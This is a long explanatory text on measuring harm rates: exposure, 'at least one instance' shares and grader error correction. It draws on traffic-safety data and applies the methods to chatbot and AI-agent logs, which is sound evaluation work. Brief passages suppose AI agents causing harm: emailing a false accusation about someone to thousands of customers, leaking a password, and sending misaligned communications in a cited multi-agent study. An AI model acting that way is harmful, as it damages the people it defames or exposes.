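Dividing events by exposure removes the effect of exposure only if the two grow in proportion. On roads they often don't. As Qin, Ivan and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Estimation of Safety Performance Functions for Two-Lane Highways*, point out, the number of crashes does not rise in a straight line with traffic volume, so a simple crash rate is unsuitable for comparing sites with different volumes. A common way to describe the relationship is

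expected events = k × exposure^β

where k is a constant and β controls the shape. Dividing by exposure gives a rate of k × exposure^(β−1). If β is 1, the rate is the same at every level of exposure. If β is below 1, the rate falls as exposure grows, and if β is above 1, it rises. A junction could then have a different crash rate next year merely because traffic had grown, with no change to its design or to how people drive through it.

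Drivers' annual mileage is one example. *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (Elvik, 2014), a report for Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, gives figures from an earlier study of drivers aged 26 to 40.

| Average distance driven in a year | Accidents per million km | Expected accidents per driver per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,272 km | 72.4 | 0.092 |
| 8,497 km | 14.7 | 0.125 |
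| 25,536 km | 5.8 | 0.148 |

The people who drive least have the highest accident rate per kilometre, more than 12 times that of the people who drive most, but they have the fewest accidents per year. When Elvik combined four such studies, drivers who covered twice the annual distance had about 38% fewer accidents per kilometre, which implies only about 25% more accidents per year.

Elvik's preferred explanation for why low-mileage drivers crash more per kilometre is that people learn with practice, so each kilometre becomes safer. Another possible explanation is that these drivers do more of their driving in cities, as IIHS notes, and there is more to collide with there. Af Wåhlberg argues that age and experience could account for the pattern, because young and inexperienced people tend to drive less. He complains that some researchers treat the pattern almost as a law of nature.

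Part of the pattern could even be an artifact of arithmetic, because annual distance is both the measure of how much someone drives and the denominator of their accident rate. A driver who understates their mileage will therefore join the low-mileage group with an inflated accident rate. Elvik demonstrates a similar problem using 159 sets of random numbers for pedestrians, vehicles and accidents. Plotting accidents per pedestrian against pedestrians per vehicle produced a convincing decline in risk as walking became more common, although the numbers were unrelated. An analyst who compares harm per message between heavy and light users of a chatbot could find a similarly false pattern if the log missed some people's messages.

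### Choosing events as the unit

Exposure is even harder to define when an accident involves two parties. Elvik recounts an example by Ezra Hauer, a traffic engineer, about whether drivers turning left should get their own signal early or late in the green phase. A left-turn crash requires a turning car and an oncoming one. If the analyst divides crashes by the number of turning cars, the late signal looks safer. If the denominator is the sum of turning and oncoming cars, the two signals look equally safe, and if it is the product, the early signal looks safer. The crash counts are the same each time, and it isn't obvious which denominator best reflects the chances of a collision. Developers will have the same difficulty with harms that arise between AI agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of possible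 pairs.

Elvik proposes measuring exposure in events instead of kilometres. He counts any event, limited in time and space, that could become an accident and that demands some attention from a road user. Examples include passing an oncoming vehicle, arriving at a junction at the same time as someone else, changing lanes, braking and taking a bend. Risk is then the proportion of these events that end in an accident. This proportion is a true probability, whereas accidents per million kilometres is not, because nobody can say how many chances of an accident a kilometre contains. He estimates very roughly that someone who drives 13,000 km a year in Norway goes through about 78,000 such events, including some 36,000 encounters with oncoming vehicles.

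The choice of unit matters because encounters between vehicles increase faster than traffic. On a two-way road, Elvik calculates encounters from the square of the traffic in each direction, so ten times the traffic means 100 times the encounters. In a Norwegian model he cites, collisions between vehicles are proportional to traffic raised to the power 1.1, so ten times the traffic brings about 12.6 times the collisions. The risk per vehicle is then 26% higher on the busier road, but the risk per encounter is 87% lower. The risk per vehicle is more useful for deciding which road to take, while the risk per encounter is more useful for judging how well drivers cope with oncoming traffic.

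Of the AI units, a tool call that could do damage most closely matches Elvik's definition. Deleting a file, sending an email and making a payment are separate acts, so a developer can count them in the logs and calculate the proportion that go wrong. Elvik acknowledges that his definition leaves out some accidents, such as a car running off a straight road with nobody else around. Agents can also cause harm without any single risky act, for instance by spending a week on work that rests on a mistaken assumption. The studies he reviews use conventional measures of exposure, so they don't show that his unit works better in practice.

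### Testing proportionality with a regression

With enough data, an analyst can estimate β. The usual tool is a count regression, which relates the expected number of events to several factors at once. Taking logarithms of the earlier formula and adding another factor gives

ln(expected events) = a + b × road type + β × ln(exposure)

Here a is a constant and b captures the effect of the type of road. The software estimates a, b and β from the data. If the plausible range for β includes 1, the data are compatible with events growing in proportion to exposure. If the whole range lies below 1, events grow more slowly than exposure, and a simple rate will make the busiest roads or users look safer than less busy ones.

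The phone-handling study has this structure, except that it fixes β at 1. Reagan and colleagues used a negative binomial regression, which suits data that vary more than chance alone would produce. They included the logarithm of driving time as an "offset", a term with this fixed coefficient, so that the regression could describe phone use as a share of driving time. Each extra 5 mph relative to the limit went with a 12% higher rate of phone handling on motorways and similar roads, and a 3.4% higher rate on main and connecting roads. The offset assumes that phone handling is proportional to driving time, so these results provide no evidence that it is. To test this, the researchers would have to estimate β and check whether it is close to 1.

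The assumption is probably reasonable here because they pooled driving by region, month, speed limit and several other conditions, then compared total phone time with total driving time in each pool. Adding more trips of the same kind to a pool should increase both totals in proportion. It is much less clear that a driver on a two-hour trip handles the phone for twice as long as on a one-hour trip. The driver might get bored and use it more, or finish their messages early and put it away.

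This distinction is useful for AI logs. If a chatbot gains a million users who behave like the existing ones, harmful replies should rise in proportion to turns. If existing users have longer conversations instead, harmful replies may rise faster or slower than turns. Suppose that 10-turn conversations contain an average of 0.01 harmful replies and 20-turn conversations contain 0.03. Doubling the length triples the number of harmful replies, so β is about 1.6, and the rate per 1,000 turns rises from 1 to 1.5. As conversations lengthen, the overall rate per turn will rise even if the model doesn't change.

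A β above 1 would not prove that long conversations cause harm. People in distress may talk for longer and raise more dangerous subjects, just as inexperience may explain why low-mileage drivers crash more per kilometre. Adding the subject of the conversation to the regression would help separate the two explanations. Until a developer has done this, it is safest to publish separate rates for short and long conversations.

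### OpenAI's figures by user and by message

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of three mental-health risks. It gave each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users ÷ messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
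| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

These figures describe users' states, not how well ChatGPT replied. Each user figure is the share of users who fell into a category at least once. The categories overlap, so adding the shares would count some people twice.

The user share is higher in every row, and a short calculation shows why. Call the number of weekly users N and the number of messages they send M. Let A be the number of affected users and F the number of flagged messages. The user share is A ÷ N and the message share is F ÷ M. Dividing one by the other gives

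(A ÷ N) ÷ (F ÷ M) = (M ÷ N) ÷ (F ÷ A)

The user share divided by the message share equals the average number of messages per user-week divided by the number of flagged messages per affected user. If users send many messages on average but the grader flags only a few from each affected user, the user share will be much higher than the message share.

We can therefore estimate how many flagged messages an affected user sends if we know how many messages people send overall. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. Dividing 26 by 7 gives between three and four flagged messages a week for each user with possible signs of psychosis or mania. For emotional attachment, dividing by 5 gives about five.

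These estimates are rough, partly because of rounding. A published figure of 0.01% could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the result for psychosis or mania could be about two to six. Usage may also have changed between July and October. Chatterji and colleagues count only users' messages. If OpenAI's message shares also include ChatGPT's replies, the average number of messages per user and the estimates both double.

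The same calculation gives between eight and nine flagged messages per affected user for suicide, but that number is misleading because OpenAI used two different definitions. Its user share covers "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", while its message share uses a broader definition that covers explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Some of the flagged messages must come from people who hinted at suicidal thoughts without revealing a plan or intent, and who are therefore missing from the user share. If OpenAI had applied the broader definition to users as well, it would have counted more users and found fewer messages per user. These figures therefore don't show that suicidal users return to the subject more often than users with signs of psychosis.

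Which share to use depends on the decision. At the July level of use, 0.07% of users is about 490,000 people, and 0.01% of messages is about 1.8 million messages a week. A health service estimating how many people might need help would start from the number of users. OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models, and it would need the number of messages to plan computing capacity for that.

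The two shares can also diverge over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up in a given period sent more messages per day as time passed. If users write more about everything, including their mental health, more of them will send at least one flagged message in a given week. The user share could then rise while the message share stays flat, even though nobody's mental health has changed.

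### Counting how many people see the harm

Social media platforms can also use views as the unit, because one harmful post may reach nobody or millions. YouTube's main measure, the Violative View Rate, is the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company estimates this rate by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. When it launched the measure, YouTube (2021) put the rate at 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, more than 70% lower than in the same quarter of 2017. Meta uses a similar measure, called prevalence, for Facebook and Instagram.

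Counting views can give a very different result from counting videos. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 harmful videos after 9 views each but misses one that gets 500,000 views. The platform has caught all but one of the 1,001 harmful videos, yet the one it missed accounts for 98% of the views. YouTube said in 2021 that it was removing 75% of violating videos before they reached ten views, so most of the videos it removes add very little to its rate of violating views.

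The rate still depends on the company's own rules and how it applies them. The NZ Herald pointed out at the launch that if YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations, the rate could fall without any change in what people watched, and that no independent auditor checked the data. In 2025, stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase in the rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The length of the reporting period also matters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the company has moved to half-yearly reporting, and a bad fortnight would hardly show in a single six-month average.

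Most chatbot replies have one reader, so counting replies and counting views give nearly the same result. But agents can also publish web pages and write to strangers. If an agent emails a false accusation about someone to 5,000 customers, a developer who counts tasks records one severe event, while a developer who counts views could record up to 5,000. The agent's log may show how many addresses it used, but the developer would usually need the email service's data to know how many people opened the message.

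## Reading "at least one instance" figures

Road agencies and AI developers often publish the share of streets, drivers or users with at least one instance of some bad behaviour. This share is easy to mistake for a rate. It rises when the behaviour becomes more frequent, but also when each one has more exposure, and it falls when the same number of instances is concentrated among fewer streets, drivers or users. Two chatbots that give harmful replies equally often can therefore have very different shares of affected users.

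### Speeding on residential streets in Charlottesville

In January 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that 38% of residential road segments around Charlottesville had at least one instance of aggressive speeding (10 mph or more over the limit) and 20% had at least one instance of reckless speeding (20 mph or more over). An instance is a single trajectory point, so one car going 10 mph over the limit at one moment in the 14 days was enough to count a segment in the 38%.

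The log covered 5,061 residential segments. The researchers dropped the 1,307 with fewer than 100 points, about a quarter of the total, because a handful of points can produce a very high percentage. The cut makes sense for percentages, but it also affects the at-least-one share. About 1,430 of the remaining 3,754 segments had some aggressive speeding. The share for the whole area would be 28% if none of the dropped segments had any, and 54% if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer 28%, because a segment with few points has few chances to record a speeding car.

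Most of the 1,430 segments had little speeding. Only 4.8% of all retained segments had aggressive speeding at 10% or more of their points, and 2.7% had it at more than 20%. Reckless speeding was even more concentrated, exceeding 10% of points on only the worst 1% of segments.

Feng and colleagues also list the ten segments with the highest percentages of aggressive speeding. Four of them show how much the amount of data varied. I calculated the last column from the other two.

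| Place in the ranking | Trajectory points | Share over the aggressive threshold | Speeding points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| 2nd | 573 | 94% | 540 |
| 5th | 7,495 | 77% | 5,800 |
| 8th | 36,342 | 71% | 25,800 |

The segment in eighth place had about 270 times as many speeding points as the one at the top, and more than half of the speeding points in the top ten. A town with money for one set of speed bumps should probably put them on the eighth-place segment. In the at-least-one share, however, each of the two counts as one segment, as does a segment where one driver sped once in a fortnight.

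Because a single data point is enough to count a segment, the share is also very sensitive to mistakes in the data. The researchers assumed a 25 mph limit on 97.2% of the segments, so wherever the real limit was 35 mph, one driver going 36 mph once in the two weeks would put the segment into the 38%. They also kept some extreme speeds that probably came from GPS errors or software matching a car to the wrong road.

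### The night-time figure

Feng and colleagues report in their abstract that speeding at night is "27 times more prevalent" than in the daytime. For each segment, they calculated the percentage of points that were aggressive speeding between 9 pm and 5 am, and the same percentage between 8 am and 4 pm. The figure of 27 is the number of segments where the night percentage was higher (1,243) divided by the number where the day percentage was higher (46).

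The figure of 27 is a ratio of two counts of segments, so it doesn't show how much more people speed at night. It would have been 27 whether the night rate on each of the 1,243 segments was a tenth higher than the day rate or ten times higher. On many of the worst segments, the night rate couldn't be 27 times the day rate, because a segment where 10% of daytime points were speeding would need a night rate of 270%. The comparison also leaves out the other 2,465 segments, most of which had no aggressive speeding at any hour.

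The lopsided count is still decent evidence that speeding was more common at night. Roads are emptier then, so if drivers were equally likely to speed at any hour, the speeding points on a segment with only one or two would usually be from the daytime. To measure the difference, the researchers could divide the number of night-time speeding points by the total number of night-time points, do the same for the daytime, and compare the two rates.

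Richard and colleagues found the opposite pattern among drivers in six states, who at most sites spent a larger share of free-flow time speeding by day than by night. Both results may be right, since the six-state data exclude slow traffic and most low-speed roads, while the Charlottesville data cover only residential streets and include slow-moving cars.

### How exposure changes the share

The effect of exposure follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every trajectory point has the same probability p of being a speeding point, and that the points are independent of each other. The chance that one point is not speeding is 1 − p. The chance that none of n points is speeding is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one is whatever remains:

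at-least-one share = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The next table applies this to segments where drivers speed at exactly the same rate, 1 point in 1,000.

| Points on the segment | Chance of at least one speeding point |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 36,342 | almost 100% |

Even if people speed equally often on two street segments, one with 100 data points would probably show no speeding, while one with 36,342 would almost certainly show some. A map of "streets with speeding" could therefore be largely a map of busy streets.

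At the top of the table, the share is close to p × n, which is 10% for 100 points. While p × n is this small, doubling either the rate or the exposure roughly doubles the share. Further down, the share levels off because most segments already have an event, and further events on those segments don't raise it.

How a map divides its roads matters for the same reason. If a mapmaker split a segment with 1,000 points into two with 500 each, the expected share would drop from 63% to 39% without any change in the driving. A longer study can raise the share. Suppose Feng and colleagues had collected another 14 days of similar data. If every segment had the same chance of recording some speeding in a fortnight, the share would have risen from 38% to 62%, because 62% of segments had no recorded speeding in the first fortnight and 62% of those would have had none in the second. If the same segments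 had speeding in both fortnights, the share would have stayed at 38%. The real result would lie between the two, so the 38% is not comparable with a figure from a one-month study elsewhere.

The chance of recording at least one false instance also rises with exposure. If the GPS wrongly recorded speeding at 1 point in 10,000, a segment with 100 points would have a 1% chance of at least one false instance, and the segment with 36,342 points would have a 97% chance.

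### When the same events fall on fewer users

So far the risk has been the same everywhere. In practice some streets invite speeding, and some users raise dangerous subjects far more often than others. If unit i has its own probability p_i and its own exposure n_i, the formula becomes

at-least-one share = 1 − average of (1 − p_i)^(n_i)

where the average runs over all the units. The effect is easiest to see with a fixed total. Take 1,000 chatbot users who each have 100 turns, and suppose that 1 turn in 1,000 is harmful overall, so that they receive about 100 harmful replies between them.

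| Who is at risk | Harmful replies in total | Users with at least one | Harmful replies per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 users equally | 100 | 95 (9.5%) | 1.05 |
| 100 users | 100 | 63 (6.3%) | 1.6 |
| 10 users | 100 | 10 (1%) | 10 |

The rate is the same in every row, but the share of users affected falls from 9.5% to 1%. A second harmful reply to the same user raises the rate but not the share, so for a given rate and equal exposure, clustering always lowers the share.

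This makes it risky to work backwards from a share to a rate. Suppose the developer in the bottom row published only that 1% of users had received a harmful reply. A reader who assumed that the risk was even would calculate about 1 harmful reply per 10,000 turns, a tenth of the true figure. The reader could avoid the mistake if the developer also published the last column, because

events per user = share of users affected × events per affected user

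The Charlottesville data show how large the error can be. If speeding points were scattered at random among segments with equal traffic, finding at least one on 38% of segments would imply an average of about 0.5 per segment. The busy segment in eighth place alone had 25,800 speeding points, or 6.9 for every segment in the study. The true average is therefore at least 14 times the one implied by the 38% share.

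Crashes on the same streets follow quite a different pattern. Feng and colleagues counted 213 recorded crashes on the area's residential segments in 2022. They occurred on 172 segments, fewer than 4% of the total. If the crashes had fallen at random on equally risky segments, about 208 segments would have had at least one. Differences in segment length and traffic could easily explain the gap between 208 and 172. Because there were so few crashes and they clustered so little, the at-least-one share is a reasonable stand-in for the crash rate, even though the same measure can work badly for a common harm in the same town.

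### When nearly everybody has done it once

Speeding research offers an extreme case. Richard and colleagues found that 99.8% of drivers went at least 10 mph over the limit at least once across all their sampled trips. The researchers sampled up to 100 trips per driver, and the average at each of the six sites was between 75 and 89. Later work has misreported the figure as the share of drivers who did so at least once per trip, which would mean that almost every driver sped on every trip.

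With that many trips, a very high share is almost inevitable. If every driver had a 7.5% chance of speeding on any given trip, 99.8% of them would speed at least once in 80 trips. Doubling the chance to 15% would raise the share by only 0.2 percentage points, to nearly 100%. At this level the measure is saturated, meaning that almost every unit already has an event, so the share barely changes when behaviour does. A safety campaign that halved speeding could leave the share almost unchanged.

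Other measures from the same study vary widely. When the researchers restricted the data to clearer cases of speeding, mainly by requiring drivers to reach 15 mph over the limit, about 90% of drivers still had at least one episode. But 37% averaged less than one episode per ten trips, and only 9% averaged more than one per trip. Speeding took up more than 5% of free-flow time for 13% of drivers overall, but that share of drivers ranged from 7% in Washington State to 28% in Florida, a fourfold difference that the 99.8% figure does not show.

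An "at least one instance" figure also hides how far speeding is concentrated in certain people, because it counts a driver who sped once the same as one who speeds often. Richard and colleagues sorted drivers into five groups by how they sped. Just over half were "infrequent speeders", who rarely sped and usually only for a moment. "High speeders" spent more than 13 times as large a share of their free-flow time speeding as infrequent speeders did.

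Even a share far from saturation can combine people who did something once with people who do it regularly. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers about the previous 30 days. About 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway. That figure includes 7.5% who had done so once and 4.2% who did it regularly, and most of the rest answered "a few times". Two other behaviours in the survey had identical at-least-one shares but different mixes of answers.

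| In the past 30 days | Typed or sent a message while driving | Drove through a light that had just turned red |
|---|---|---|
| Just once | 8.0% | 15.5% |
| A few times | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| Fairly often or regularly | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| **At least once** | **28%** | **28%** |

More than half of the people who admitted running a red light had done it only once, compared with fewer than a third of those who admitted typing a message while driving. Typing was therefore probably more frequent, though the survey doesn't give exact counts and people may misremember or play down what they did. Zhang and Steinbach seem to have noticed the problem, because they grouped people who had done something only once with those who had never done it when they looked for what predicts risky driving.

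### Trips with phone use and time on the phone

An at-least-one share and a rate moved in opposite directions in data on drivers' phone use. Cambridge Mobile Telematics (CMT) supplies the tracking technology behind insurers' safe-driving apps. CMT's *The State of US Road Risk* reports both the percentage of trips on which drivers touched their phone screen and the seconds they spent doing so per hour of driving.

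| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with any screen use | 53.6% | 57.9% | 52.7% |
| Seconds of screen use per hour | 107 | 134 | 116 |

Both measures rose until 2022 and then fell. By 2024 the share of trips was slightly lower than in 2020, but drivers spent over 8% more time on their screens. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that the problem was back to its 2020 level. Drivers who used their phones at all probably used them for longer. If average trip length did not change, screen time per affected trip rose by about 10%.

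Handheld calls show a similar split over a shorter period. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of trips with such a call fell from 3.6% to 3.3%, while the time spent on them rose from 26 to 28 seconds per hour. All these figures come from customers of insurance that tracks their driving, and the mix of customers may have changed from year to year.

The share of trips with any phone use also depends on how long the trips are. If drivers were equally likely to pick up the phone at any moment, doubling the length of every trip would raise the 2024 share from 53% to about 78%. According to IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026), the study of phone handling by Reagan and colleagues included only trips of at least 18 minutes, which would have raised the share with any phone use. The researchers avoided this particular distortion by dividing handling time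 by driving time.

Time is probably the better measure for crash risk, because a driver who looks at a screen for two minutes has more chances to hit something than one who taps it once. The share of trips would be more useful for designing an app that blocks the phone at the start of a trip, since it shows how many trips the app would affect.

### The chance that a chatbot user meets a harmful reply

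The formula can also convert a rate per turn into a user's chance of receiving at least one harmful reply. This is useful when a log has no account identifiers, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, because nobody can count the affected users. If a hypothetical chatbot gives 3.7 flagged self-harm replies per 100,000 turns and every turn carries the same risk, a user with 50 turns has a 0.18% chance of receiving at least one such reply, and a user with 500 turns has a 1.8% chance.

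Not every turn carries the same risk, because most people never mention self-harm to a chatbot. The last column below keeps the overall rate at 3.7 per 100,000 but uses the purely illustrative assumption that all of the risk falls on 1 user in 100.

| Turns per user | Users affected if risk is even | Users affected if 1 in 100 bears all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18% | 0.17% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 0.84% |
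| 5,000 | 17% | 1.0% |

At 50 turns the two columns are almost the same, because events are so rare that few users experience more than one, whether or not the risk is concentrated. A developer who looked only at the share of users affected in a short window could not tell whether it was. At 5,000 turns the columns differ 17-fold, because all the vulnerable users have been affected by then and nobody else is at risk.

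The last column also greatly understates the share of vulnerable users affected. When 0.84% of all users are affected, 84% of the vulnerable 1% are. A developer who publishes the share for all users should therefore also publish the share for users who brought up the subject, which means using opportunities to choose which users to count as well as which turns.

A share of users also needs a time window. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a group used ChatGPT in each of four weeks and 0.07% of them showed signs each week, the share showing signs at least once in the four weeks could be as low as 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, or as high as 0.28%, if they were different people every week. Readers cannot tell from the weekly figure alone where in that range the four-week share falls.

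The share of conversations with at least one instance of harm also depends on how long the conversations are. Anthropic's researchers reported a share of this kind when they rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential for reality distortion. If conversations became longer, that percentage could rise even if Claude were no more likely to go wrong at any given point.

### Converting a share back into a rate

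Sometimes an analyst has only yes-or-no data, for example because a grader marks whole conversations as harmful or harmless without counting the harmful turns. It is still possible to estimate a rate if the lengths of the conversations are known. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. Writing the rate per turn as r and the number of turns as n gives

share = 1 − e^(−r × n)

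and rearranging gives

r = −ln(1 − share) ÷ n

Suppose that 1.0% of 10-turn conversations and 3.9% of 40-turn conversations contain at least one harmful reply. Both figures convert to about 1 harmful reply per 1,000 turns, so the nearly fourfold difference between them is due entirely to conversation length.

Converting the overall share using the average length gives the wrong answer when lengths vary. A chatbot might give 10 harmful replies per 1,000 turns, with half of its conversations lasting 10 turns and half lasting 190, for an average of 100. The share with at least one harmful reply is 9.5% for the short conversations and 85% for the long ones, or 47% overall. Putting 47% and 100 turns into the formula gives 6.4 per 1,000, which is about a third too low. The estimate is low because most long conversations contain at least one harmful reply, and additional ones in the same conversation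 don't raise the share.

The solution is to let each conversation keep its own length. Taking logarithms twice turns the relationship into a straight line:

ln(−ln(1 − share)) = ln(r) + ln(n)

The expression on the left is called the complementary log-log of the share. Statistical software can estimate r by fitting this equation to a list of conversations that records each one's length and whether it had at least one instance. The logarithm of the length is an offset, a term with its coefficient fixed at 1, which Reagan and colleagues also used for driving time. The analyst can add other factors, such as the conversation's subject or the model version, and compare rates across subjects or versions even if some tend to have longer conversations.

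As with driving time, it is worth checking whether the coefficient on ln(n) is close to 1. A coefficient well below 1 could mean that the risk is concentrated in certain conversations, or that harm tends to happen early in a conversation. The yes-or-no data alone may not distinguish these explanations.

When almost every driver has sped at least once, no formula can reliably recover the number of episodes from that share. Richard and colleagues found that 99.8% of drivers sped at least once, which converts to −ln(1 − 0.998), or about 6.2 speeding episodes per driver. They recorded an average of 2.75 episodes per trip, or more than 200 per driver over 80 trips. The estimate is so poor partly because some drivers speed much more than others, and partly because it depends entirely on the five or six people in the sample who never sped. If every driver had sped, the formula would give infinity.

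Clustering within a conversation causes a milder problem. If a chatbot that gives one harmful reply usually gives several in a row, the converted figure will be closer to the rate at which these episodes begin than to the rate of harmful replies. An engineer trying to prevent such episodes may well prefer that figure, as long as it is labeled as a rate of episodes.

### When the share is the right measure

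An at-least-one share is the right measure when the question is how many people, streets or organisations an event has affected. If a developer discovers that a model has been giving dangerous advice about medicines, it needs to know how many users to contact, which it can't work out from the number of harmful replies. The share also suits harms where the first event does nearly all the damage. Once an agent has leaked a customer's password, the account is compromised, and leaking the same password again makes little difference.

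For behaviour that does more damage each time it recurs, a threshold above one instance is often more useful. The 4.8% of Charlottesville segments where at least a tenth of the points were aggressive speeding would help a road engineer more than the 38% with at least one such point, because the smaller figure identifies streets with a persistent problem. A chatbot developer could similarly report the share of users with harmful replies in three or more separate conversations. A few cars can determine the percentage on a quiet street, so a minimum amount of exposure is still necessary.

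Comparisons between shares require equal exposure. CMT partly achieves this by basing most of its year-on-year comparisons on each driver's first 14 days with the app, though some people drive far more than others in that time. A developer could equalise exposure exactly by counting only the first 50 turns of every user who had at least 50 in a month. This would leave out light users and anything that happens to heavy users after their fiftieth turn. If the harm occurs in those later turns, the developer would have to publish a second figure for them.

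## Correcting for errors in detection

The accuracy of a rate or an at-least-one share depends on the labels used to calculate it, and in an AI log those labels usually come from a grader. A few wrong labels make little difference when a behaviour is common, but when it is rare, a grader that labels 99.9% of harmless turns correctly can still produce a rate more than ten times too high.

### Why a good grader can give a bad rate

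Suppose 10 of every 100,000 chatbot turns are severe events. The grader's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless turns.

| | Turns | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless turns | 99,990 | 100 | 99,890 |
| **Total** | 100,000 | 109 | 99,891 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged turns, about 8%, contain real harm. A developer who published the flag rate would report 109 events per 100,000 turns, nearly 11 times the true rate.

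Harmless turns outnumber severe events by about 10,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless turns produces more flags than the severe events do. On a test set where 10% of turns were harmful, 99% of the same grader's flags would be correct. A developer who checks a grader only on a test set full of harmful examples can therefore greatly overestimate how well it will perform on ordinary traffic.

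For more than a year, Pinterest has used a model to label a daily sample of posts and estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and shows that for rare violations, false flags matter much more than missed ones. A grader that misses half of all violations can at worst halve the measured rate, but false flags can multiply it many times over. By the paper's formula, the grader in the table would overstate the rate of anything rarer than about 1% of turns and understate the rate of anything more common. Pinterest treats a sudden rise in its figures as suspect until staff have checked the posts behind it.

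### Working back from flags to events

If we know the grader's error rates, we can work backwards. The flag rate is the sum of the real events the grader catches and the harmless items it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

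true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the false flags, and the denominator mainly scales the result up to account for missed events. For the chatbot, the numerator is 0.00109 + 0.999 − 1, or 0.00009, and the denominator is 0.899. Dividing gives 0.0001, or 10 events per 100,000 turns, which is the correct rate.

The answer depends heavily on the specificity. Each row below starts from the same 109 flags.

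| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected events per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 45% | 99.9% | 20 |
| 90% | 99.95% | 66 |
| 90% | 99.89% | −1 |

Halving the sensitivity only doubles the estimate, but raising the specificity by 0.05 percentage points multiplies it by more than six. The estimate in the last row is impossible because it is negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the correction gives a negative result whenever the flag rate is lower than the assumed rate of false flags.

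Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a great deal of human labelling. Suppose people confirm that 10,000 turns are harmless, and the grader has flagged 10 of them. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but with so few false flags, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to nearly 70 per 100,000. To get within 5 per 100,000 of the true rate, the developer would need human labels on about 1.9 million harmless turns. Dobi and colleagues concentrate their human labelling on harmless posts for this reason. They apply the correction only when the rate of false flags exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when errors grow large enough to look like a trend. In the chatbot example, the rate of false flags is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate.

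The correction can be imprecise even for common behaviour. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails that AI agents sent in a simulated market. One stage of its grading had a measured sensitivity of 57.1% and a specificity of 97.7%. The corrected estimate was 18.7%, with a 95% interval from 6.7% to 55.7%.

The formula also doesn't help when a grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the types of defect, and on one set of conversations it flagged none. If there are no flags and the analyst assumes no false ones, the corrected rate is zero whatever the sensitivity, so we learn almost nothing from it about how many defects there were.

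### When the errors fall in the same places

The correction also assumes that mistakes are equally likely throughout the log. That assumption can fail badly in vehicle data. Satellite positions are often several metres off, and the software that matches each trajectory point to a road sometimes picks the wrong one. A motorway might run beside a quiet service road with a 30 mph limit and carry 100 times as many points. If the software puts 1 motorway point in 1,000 on the service road, it adds 100 false points for every 1,000 real ones there. About 9% of the points on the service road will then show cars at motorway speed, even if nobody ever speeds on it. The error rate across the whole county is tiny, but almost all the errors are on roads next to motorways. Similarly, the assumed speed limits in Charlottesville affected the same streets every day.

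Noise in the positions also distorts any speed calculated from them. If two points three seconds apart are each off by 5 metres in opposite directions, the speed is wrong by about 7 mph. Analysts can catch many of the larger errors because they imply impossible movements, such as a car jumping between parallel roads or accelerating from 25 to 110 mph in three seconds, but chat logs have no such physical limits to check against.

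A grader's error rates can depend on which model wrote the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures grader quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. When Google's Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. If a developer measured the grader's error rates on one model and used them to correct the results for another, the corrected results could be badly wrong. In one of Fiedler's tests, this reversed which model looked better. Fiedler recommends checking the score before trusting any corrected estimate, but a good score isn't enough for rare events. The grader in the chatbot example scores 0.899, and its corrected rate is still too imprecise to be useful without millions of human labels.

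### Reviewing flagged and unflagged turns

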